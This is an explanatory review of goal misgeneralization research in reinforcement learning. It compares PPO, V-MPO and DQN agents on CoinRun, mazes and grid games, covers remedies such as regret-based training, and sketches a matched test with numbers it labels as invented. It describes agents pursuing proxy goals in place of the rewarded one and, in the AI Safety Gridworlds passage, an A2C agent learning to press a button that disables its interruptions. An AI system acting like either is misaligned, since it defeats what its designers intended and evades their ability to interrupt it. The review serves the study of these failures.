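A PPO agent has a policy and a critic, which estimates the value of each situation. Langosco and colleagues also compared the CoinRun critic's estimates on 950 screens from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else. Having a coin in view made no significant difference at any stage.

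They also mapped how strongly each pixel affects the value estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and saws sometimes did too. The maps can't reliably show whether an object raises or lowers the value. For example, they found that a saw may appear to raise it. They conclude from the maps only that the wall seems to matter more than the coin, and that the coin may still matter somewhat. Comparing values with and without a coin gives stronger evidence because it directly measures what the coin's presence changes.

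On the training levels, the wall is a good basis for predicting the return, because it always stands next to the coin and an agent that has come that far has survived most of the level's dangers. The value rises as the agent approaches, probably more because less danger remains than because the coin is closer. These agents used a discount of 0.999, so being 100 steps away lowers the coin's value by only about a tenth if the agent is sure to reach it.

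The critic's mistake appears only when the coin is not at the end wall. The critic then predicts a high return at the wall, although there is nothing to collect there. In this sense, the critic, like the policy, has learned a proxy for the coin.

### The passable wall

An agent that runs to the end of the level might have either of two proxy goals: moving right or reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these by letting the agent pass through the end wall. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through.

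The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. If it had a 3% chance of stopping each time, the probability of 114 passes in a row would be only about 3%. The policy's goal was therefore much closer to "move right" than to "go to the wall".

The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, where the coin normally is in training. In the episode the paper shows in detail, the value peaked at around step 35, and the agent kept moving past that point. If the agent had been trying to stay where its critic predicted the highest return, it would have stopped. Langosco and colleagues describe the policy's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because moving right is a proxy for reaching the wall, which is itself a proxy for reaching the coin.

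The policy and the critic can disagree even though the critic helps train the policy. The critic's advantage estimates only affect actions that the agent takes in training, and no training episode continues beyond the coin. "Always move right" and "move right until the wall" would earn almost the same advantages on those levels, and PPO's training doesn't force the policy to agree with the critic anywhere else.

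Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to learn different things from the same experience. They may instead have learned different things because they had different tasks, as in Raileanu and Fergus's account of value overfitting. The wall helps the critic predict the return, but the policy only has to choose a direction, which in CoinRun is nearly always to the right. The actor and critic shared the layers that process the image, so information about the wall was available to both, but the policy may not have needed it.

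We should also be careful about treating the critic's values as a goal, because the critic estimates the reward the agent will receive if it keeps following its current policy. If the coin is behind the agent and the agent never turns back, the true value beyond the wall is zero. The drop in value after the agent passes through the wall is therefore correct, and the error is the high value just before it. The screens beyond the wall were also unlike anything in training, so the critic's output there is an extrapolation.

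More importantly, the critic didn't influence what the agent did in this test, though it would if training continued. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 9 to the spot before the wall and 5 to the spot beyond it. Going through the wall would then have an advantage of about 5 − 9 = −4, and PPO would make the agent less likely to do it again. The policy might learn to stop at the wall until the critic learned that there was no reward there either. The researchers didn't run this experiment.

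The results therefore show that a PPO agent's policy and value estimate can favor different outcomes when the level changes. They don't show what an agent would do if it chose its actions using such values. PPO's critic estimates the value of a state, whereas an agent like DQN estimates the value of each action in that state, and the two kinds of estimate may not generalize in the same way.

### Later experiments and the algorithms they used

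Three later papers study the same kind of game. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in their paper *CoinRun*, tried to make an agent pursue the coin without rewarding it on the changed levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied which training levels prevent goal misgeneralization. The learning algorithm matters because only a test of value-based agents could show directly how they misgeneralize.

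| Study | Learning algorithm | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | PPO | CoinRun, Maze, Keys and Chests |
| Shah and colleagues | V-MPO | CoinRun, two grid games |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Not named; the ordinary agent follows the setup of Langosco and colleagues | CoinRun |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | PPO | Three maze games on a grid |

The V-MPO results show that the problem isn't specific to PPO's way of updating the policy. But V-MPO, like PPO, learns from fresh play and trains a policy alongside a value estimate, and none of the four papers reports testing DQN or any of its descendants.

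Shah and colleagues trained ten V-MPO agents on CoinRun and tested each on 1,000 episodes. Agents that had always seen the coin at the end of the level still ran to the end when the coin was moved. To check how much of their reward was accidental, the researchers made the coin invisible and retested the same agents. The scores were nearly identical, so these agents seem to have ignored the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues' PPO agents did slightly better with a visible coin than with an invisible one. The two experiments differ in the algorithm, the network and the number of training levels, any of which could explain the different results.

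The V-MPO agents also had a form of memory, which the PPO agents lacked. Once a coin is off the screen, a PPO agent has no record of having missed it. But the agents with memory ignored the coin too, so a lack of memory can't fully explain why the PPO agents did.

Armstrong and colleagues instead compared their ordinary agent with a simple program that moved right and sometimes jumped. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 changed levels, and the program in 55.5%. They think the agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Making the coin invisible is a better control for this, because it leaves the agent's skill at staying alive unchanged. But the agent's behavior is fairly clear in one of their examples, where the coin is in full view behind the agent and the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever.

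Their remedy is an algorithm called ACE, which looks for different reward functions that fit the training levels equally well. The agent collected screens from 50 changed levels, without any rewards. ACE compared them with the training screens and produced two candidates, one that rewarded getting to the right and one that rewarded getting the coin. A person then picked the correct one by looking at an example of each. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. A version that maximized the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%.

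The paper's title claims to solve goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The paper doesn't report how many of these misses were deaths and how many were runs past the coin. The result is also hard to check because ACE is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how it finds the candidates. Still, 100,000 steps is only 0.05% of the ordinary agent's training. If the ACE agent started from similar training, as the description suggests, CoinRun agents can quickly learn to get the coin. This would satisfy Shah and colleagues' extra condition that the agent is capable of the intended goal.

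### Which training levels prevent it

If the training levels don't distinguish two goals, the obvious remedy is to add levels that do. It is hard to know how many an agent needs and how different they have to be.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. When it could appear anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, the agents learned to find it anywhere in the test levels. The game places the coin at steps of 10%, so in training it would be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, and away from the end in about two thirds of the levels.

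Langosco and colleagues found less transfer in Maze. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region in steps, from size 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept favoring the corner until the region was quite large, possibly because going to the corner still gets an agent most of the way to the cheese.

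Training can also lack variety because its episodes are too short. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues designed, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They had eaten apples in training and had never been rewarded for picking up a shield, so their rewards contained the information they needed to tell that only apples were worth points. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

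Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain in theory why rare training levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the rewarded one may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere plays the other levels perfectly and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, or 0.01 if 1% of the levels distinguish the goals. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can end with this agent. The theorem shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how likely this is.

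They tested this with PPO on three games similar to those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In the second, it is usually on a dish that can also appear elsewhere. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. Agents trained in the ordinary way needed about 10% of distinguishing levels in the corner and keys games, but only about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

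A low score on the distinguishing levels could also have meant that the agents weren't able to play them well. To check this, the researchers scored the agents on the proxy goal, which had never been used as a reward. Where agents did badly at reaching the cheese, they did well at reaching the corner or the dish. In the keys game, the researchers counted the keys an agent was carrying, since more than three are useless in levels with three chests. The agents also played the ordinary levels well. These results are good evidence that the low scores came from goal misgeneralization.

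The dish game also shows that the form of the observations can influence which goal an agent learns. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. The researchers gave the cheese one grid and the dish six identical ones, to encourage the agent to learn the wrong goal. With only one grid for the dish, agents were fairly resistant to goal misgeneralization even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish, even though the rewards were the same.

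Instead of waiting for rare levels to come up, a program can look for levels on which the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, which is the best possible expected return on a level $\theta$ minus the agent's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

The program chooses training levels with high regret, while the agent learns to reduce it. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program chooses more of them. In the ideal case, this rules out goal misgeneralization. If the agent can see which level it is in, the best possible policy has no regret on any level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels the program could have chosen, including the mix the agent faces later.

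Choosing the levels with the lowest return instead doesn't work. When the researchers tried this in the corner game, about 80% of the levels the program collected were mazes with unreachable cheese, and the agents learned little. Such mazes have zero regret because no policy could do better.

In practice, the regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization at lower values of $\alpha$ than ordinary training did. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best method, which also makes altered copies of high-regret levels, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Longer training helped much less. In the dish game, when distinguishing levels were very rare, ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

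That best method had an unrealistic advantage, because another program calculated the highest possible return on each level. Without that program, the researchers had to estimate this maximum from the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. If the agent has never played a level well, the estimate is too low and the level's regret looks small. This happened in Keys and Chests, where the agent seldom gets a high return by chance on levels with few chests. The method that copied and altered levels did worse there than ordinary training.

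All these remedies also need a source of distinguishing levels. When $\alpha$ was zero, regret-based training worked only if the program could create such levels through its own edits, for instance by moving the cheese. The designers need a generator that can produce levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behavior, and a reward that remains correct on those levels, but they don't have to know the proxy goal in advance.

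## Would a value-based agent misgeneralize differently? The nearest evidence

A brief search of research papers found no test of goal misgeneralization in DQN or its descendants. One may exist, since the search didn't cover blogs, forums or code repositories. The nearest comparison is in *Bad Habits*, where Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained DQN and PPO on three small grid games and then forced the agents off their usual paths. DQN kept playing perfectly while PPO got worse, which reverses their usual ranking on Procgen.

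### Agents that learn a habit

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a maze, where it sees a green or purple signal that is visible only from there. It has to walk to the other end and enter the goal of the same color. The correct goal gives a reward of 1, the other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent can remember the color because its input includes its last ten observations.

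A trained agent no longer needs to remember. Once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its position gives the color away, and it can just walk on to the goal at the end of its current path. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own policy creates a correlation that vanishes when something changes its route. Write $\Phi(s)$ for the part of the state $s$ that the agent uses, here its position. The policy $\pi$ confounds $\Phi$ if, for some state and action,

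$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(\text{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same holds for what happens next. The left side is the reward in those situations matching $\Phi(s)$ that the policy actually visits. The right side covers every matching situation, however the agent got there. A trained agent always earns 1 by stepping onto the green goal. If someone carried it to the square beside that goal, the same step could earn 1 or −1.

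Each of the three games lets the agent drop a piece of information during training that it needs in the test:

| Game | What the agent can stop using | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The color of the signal | Ice slides the agent onto the other path |
| Key2Door | Whether it has picked up the key | The agent starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | Which of two rows it is in | A sign forces it out of its usual row |

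The results are averages over ten runs. PPO's test return at first rose with its training return, then fell as the agent settled on one route. The agents had apparently learned what they needed for the test and then lost it. To check this in the T-Maze, the researchers switched the color in PPO's remembered observations and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the color strongly affected PPO's choice on the last square of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it did so only at the start. DQN reached the best possible return in both versions of each game and kept it long after settling on a route.

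In Jiang and colleagues' five-by-five grid, Q-learning with random exploration did worst from a new starting corner. This seems to conflict with the T-Maze result, but the Q-learning agents failed on squares they had rarely visited, whereas the PPO agent in the T-Maze had visited the relevant squares and forgotten what to do there. The Q-learning agents also stored their values in a table, which can't lose information the way a network can.

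### Old data, and a setting in PPO

Suau and colleagues attribute DQN's success to its replay memory, which mixes play from many earlier versions of the policy. Their DQN agents began with entirely random actions and stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. The agents coped with the changed games when the memory held 100,000 steps, but their test returns fell when it held only 10,000. By step 30,000, the smaller memory contained only play from the settled policy and none from the exploration period.

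More varied play could make up for a small memory. In the T-Maze and Diversion, DQN did better with the small memory if it continued to take 10% of its actions at random. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones helped it in the same two games. So either agent could fail or succeed, depending on the data it trained on. The results don't suggest that acting on learned values protected DQN.

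Randomness didn't help in Key2Door. Figures from a follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), suggest why. In its slightly different version of the game, an agent that moves at random lacks the key on 17% of its visits to the last square before the door. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time lacks it on fewer than one visit in a thousand. A little noise therefore produces almost no examples of the situation the agent needs to learn about.

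The benefit of a large memory may not extend to Procgen. *Bad Habits* measures agents for up to 100,000 steps, so the larger memory could probably hold everything the agent had done. A typical memory of a million steps holds 4% of a standard 25-million-step Procgen run, and 0.5% of a run as long as those of Langosco and colleagues. However, DQN agents on Procgen usually keep exploring throughout training, which would partly offset the memory's smaller share of the run.

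PPO's failure may also come from a common setting. PPO normally uses advantages to decide how strongly to raise or lower an action's probability, and Suau compared them with plain action values. If the agent uses only $\Phi(s)$, the advantage can be written as

$$A_\Phi(s,a) = \left(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\right)\left(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\right),$$

where $P$ is how often this state and action occur among all those that match $\Phi(s)$, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the others. The first factor shrinks the effect of common experiences.

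Suppose an agent that ignores everything except its position is on the last square before the door. Moving right is worth 1 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't.

| How often the agent takes the best action | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 90% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With advantages, each rare visit without the key makes the agent much less likely to move right, while the common visits with the key have almost no effect. Plain action values are 1 with the key and 0 without it, so a visit without the key never makes the agent less likely to move right.

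Most PPO implementations normalize the advantages in each batch to have a standard spread. Late in training, nearly all of them are tiny, and normalization makes them large again. Suau suggests this is why PPO failed in the earlier experiments. In his tests, PPO with unnormalized advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three games. Normalizing the advantages made PPO fail the Key2Door test.

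PPO agents that used plain action values also did badly, but this is not evidence against DQN, because they still chose actions with a policy and learned only from fresh play. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex games, since the three tested were designed to expose the problem.

### Were these failures of goal or of capability?

*Bad Habits* reports returns, which don't show what kind of failure occurred. The T-Maze failure looks most like goal misgeneralization. An agent that has seen green and then slides onto the purple path presumably walks straight to the purple goal, as if it aimed to reach whichever goal is at the end of its path. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent could reach the correct goal after a little extra training. This seems likely, because PPO used the signal earlier in training, but nobody tested it.

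In Key2Door, the agent starts close to the door and apparently goes to it without the key. It could be pursuing a proxy goal, "get to the door", or just repeating a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues' formal test compares goal-directed and reactive explanations of a path, but this path provides very little evidence to distinguish them. It may be only one move long, and an agent that chose between left and right at random would make that move half the time.

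Diversion seems closer to a capability failure. An agent that ignores its row will act in the bottom row as if it were still in the top one. If it gets stuck or wanders, it isn't competently pursuing anything.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, which involves shortcut reward functions, from the shortcut policies in *Bad Habits*. For predicting how DQN would behave in CoinRun, it matters more whether the training data includes experiences that distinguish the intended behavior from the shortcut. An agent exploring the T-Maze sometimes reaches the purple goal after seeing green, and a large replay memory can preserve those steps. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end, so neither exploration nor a replay memory of any size can provide examples of it elsewhere.

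The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues about rare distinguishing levels supports the same conclusion, because it doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. It also shows that the loss after training can be large. Suppose distinguishing levels are rare enough in training for the theorem to apply but make up 90% of the levels in use, and pursuing the proxy goal can lose more than half of the maximum return on each. An agent's average return in use could then be more than 0.45 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. This could happen with a DQN agent as well as a PPO agent.

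Replay could make a difference if distinguishing levels are rare but not absent. When an agent finds a coin in an unexpected place, the reward produces a large prediction error, and prioritized replay would repeat that step more often. This resembles training on high-regret levels, which prevented goal misgeneralization in several of the games Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied. It is unclear whether prioritized replay would do the same for DQN, especially as it does not seem to help on Procgen.

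Learning from old data could also make misgeneralization worse. In one grid game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learned continuously, and the game never restarted. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always brought more reward. As it improved, it cut down nearly every tree and then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to spare some. The agent used V-MPO, which learns from fresh play. A DQN agent would have had a memory full of steps from when trees were plentiful, so it might have taken even longer to learn to spare them.

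### Other comparisons on grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) compared Rainbow with A2C, a policy-gradient agent with a critic. In a game with lava, the researchers changed the environment after a million training steps. Rainbow's average return in the changed version was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Both did badly, and the returns don't show what either agent was heading for.

Another game gives clearer evidence that the learning rule can affect what an agent does. In this game, the agent is sometimes interrupted, and it can press a button to turn the interruptions off. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow behaved as if there were no interruptions, as earlier theory had predicted. Rainbow uses Q-learning, whose target is based on the best next action, so an interruption that overrides the agent's actions need not change the values it learns. A2C learns from what happens, including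 the interruptions. The result shows that agents from the two families can behave differently with the same rewards, for reasons other than skill. It is not an example of goal misgeneralization, because pressing the button raised A2C's reward in training.

One such result is weak evidence about other situations. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) trained DQN, A2C and PPO on a grid and changed different parts of the task while the agents continued to learn. The agents' ranking depended on which part had changed, and none was best in every case. The researchers measured how far performance dropped and how well it recovered, not which goals the agents pursued.

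They classify changes by their source, such as the starting state or the effects of actions. Starting near the door in Key2Door and moving the coin in CoinRun both count as changes to the starting state. But changes of the same type can require very different kinds of generalization. The Key2Door agent had stood on its new starting square in training, while the CoinRun agent had never seen a coin away from the end of the level.

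### Can a DQN agent's values and behavior diverge?

In the passable-wall experiment, a PPO agent ran past the spot that its critic rated highest. Although DQN has no separate policy, its values and behavior could still diverge like this over the course of a level. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimate in its current state, but its estimates in one state aren't guaranteed to be consistent with those in the next.

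Suppose a DQN agent with a discount of 0.99 has just passed through the end wall. Its highest action value at the spot before the wall is 9. Moving left would return it to that spot with no immediate reward, so by the Bellman equation "left" should be worth 0.99 × 9, or about 8.9. But the network gives "left" a value of 5.0 and "right" a value of 5.1, so the agent goes right, away from a spot it values much more highly. The pattern would look the same as in PPO, with values that peak at the wall and an agent that keeps going.

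Such estimates are plausible because DQN's training reduces disagreements only on steps in its memory, which would include none from beyond the wall. Going right was slightly better than going left on nearly every training screen, so the network could easily estimate the same small advantage beyond the wall.

If the network instead gave "left" its correct value of 8.9, the agent would turn back. But before the wall, it would probably still rate "right" highest, since that was the way to the coin in training. It might then pass back and forth through the wall until the episode ended. The PPO agents did nothing like this, so repeating the experiment with DQN could reveal a difference in behavior. These values are invented, and the search found no measurements of how inconsistent trained agents' estimates are between states.

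A DQN agent whose value estimates satisfied the Bellman equation everywhere could not misgeneralize its goal. With a discount below 1, the equation for a fully observed game has only one solution, the correct values $Q^*$, and an agent that acts on those would get the coin. So if a DQN agent runs past a coin it could have reached, its estimates must violate the equation somewhere.

These violations might help researchers identify the agent's goal. For any step, they can calculate the reward that would make the two estimates agree:

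$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

In the example, the implied reward for stepping back to the wall is 5.0 − 8.9 = −3.9, so the agent acts as if turning back carried a heavy penalty. Every greedy agent acts optimally for its own implied rewards, even one that does nothing useful, so having such rewards doesn't show that an agent has a goal. But if the implied rewards were close to zero except when the agent arrived at the end wall, that would be good evidence that reaching the wall was its proxy goal. Unrelated bonuses and penalties throughout the level would suggest a collection of habits instead.

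### The usual tests favor PPO

The standard tests of goal misgeneralization adapt CoinRun, Maze and Heist, and EDE scored below PPO on new levels of all three games. Both agents trained on 200 levels, and value-based agents might do better with the 100,000 that Langosco and colleagues used. But Rainbow had early difficulties on Procgen even with unlimited levels, so more levels may not be enough. Before comparing the goals of value-based and policy-gradient agents, researchers would need a value-based agent that reliably finishes ordinary levels.

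A lack of skill can hide goal misgeneralization. If an agent dies on the way to the coin, we can't tell whether it would have ignored the coin, and an agent that wanders around a maze may find the cheese by accident. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which an agent has to visit colored spheres in the right order and learns to follow an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and lost many points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. With both changes, the agent would probably have scored higher than with the wrong-order partner alone, because being stuck would have kept it away from the wrong spheres.

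One remedy is to build a test from a game that both agents play well. FruitBot, where a robot collects fruit and avoids other objects, is a good candidate because the two agents score about the same on it. The training levels could have fruit only on the left side, and the test levels only on the right. A robot that had learned to stay on the left would miss the fruit without necessarily dying. BigFish is less suitable because EDE is far better at it than PPO, which would only reverse the imbalance. Small grid games are another option, since DQN played all three games in *Bad Habits* perfectly.

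### A matched test

Suppose researchers do use CoinRun and run one PPO agent and one DQN agent on the same 100 levels, each with the coin moved away from the end. These results are invented:

| Outcome | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the coin and reaches the end | 60 | 44 |
| Takes the coin | 30 | 22 |
| Dies | 10 | 34 |
| Skips as a share of all runs | 60% | 44% |
| Skips as a share of runs without a death | 67% | 67% |

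Among the runs that didn't end in death, PPO and DQN agents skipped the coin equally often. PPO had a higher rate of goal misgeneralization across all runs, but DQN died more than three times as often, so that difference could be entirely due to skill.

Leaving out the deaths also introduces a bias, because taking the coin ends the episode, while an agent that skips it can still die later in the level. Suppose 6 of PPO's deaths and 24 of DQN's came after the agent had passed a coin it could have taken. PPO would then have skipped the coin in 66 of the 96 runs that reached it (69%) and DQN in 68 of 90 (76%), so DQN now looks worse. Researchers should therefore record what an agent does when it reaches the coin, whether or not it survives afterwards.

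Runs that time out need their own category, because a greedy agent can get stuck in front of a wall for the rest of the run. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) separates timeouts from deaths. It counts how often agents on small grids reach the goal and how often they end in lava, and treats running out of time as an acceptable failure.

Brown and Young (2026) offer another useful method in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors, then put each agent in mazes with two objects. For every pair of objects, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, within 200 steps. They gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one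 object over the other. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them.

The same analysis would show whether DQN's choices are as coherent as PPO's. If one set of scores fitted PPO's choices but not DQN's, we would have less reason to think the DQN agent has a goal, even if it reached the wrong object just as often.

A fair comparison also needs levels that both agents can finish. Researchers can find these by first running each agent several times on the same levels with the coin in its usual place. If PPO finishes 90 of 100 levels and DQN finishes 66, both can finish between 56 and 66 of them. These will tend to be the easier levels, where an agent may be more likely to touch the coin by accident.

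The invisible-coin test corrects for such accidents, but each agent needs its own base rate because the two may run and jump differently. Suppose both take a visible coin in a third of the shared levels. If PPO takes an invisible coin in 30% of them and DQN in 20%, seeing the coin adds only about 3 percentage points for PPO but 13 for DQN. Comparing only how often the agents skip the visible coin would miss this difference.

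Both agents should also train on the same levels for the same number of steps, with the same discount, the same type of network and similar effort in tuning their settings. The network matters because it may affect which features become goals. Brown and Young found that their agents' choices usually depended more on shape than on color, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent preferred the familiar color to the familiar shape.

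Even when trained on the same levels, each agent collects its own data. Researchers could train DQN with a small and a large replay memory, and PPO with and without normalized advantages, to see whether the differences found in *Bad Habits* carry over to goals. They could also vary the share of training levels with a moved coin, starting from zero. If DQN needed a smaller share than PPO to learn to pursue the coin, and an even smaller share with a larger memory, replay would be the likely cause.

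Finally, one trained agent from each family is not enough. With 90 and 66 runs that didn't end in death, the difference between the two skip rates has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Running more levels would reduce that margin but wouldn't show how much agents within a family differ. If skip rates typically varied by 10 points within a family, even ten agents from each would leave a margin of about 9 points.
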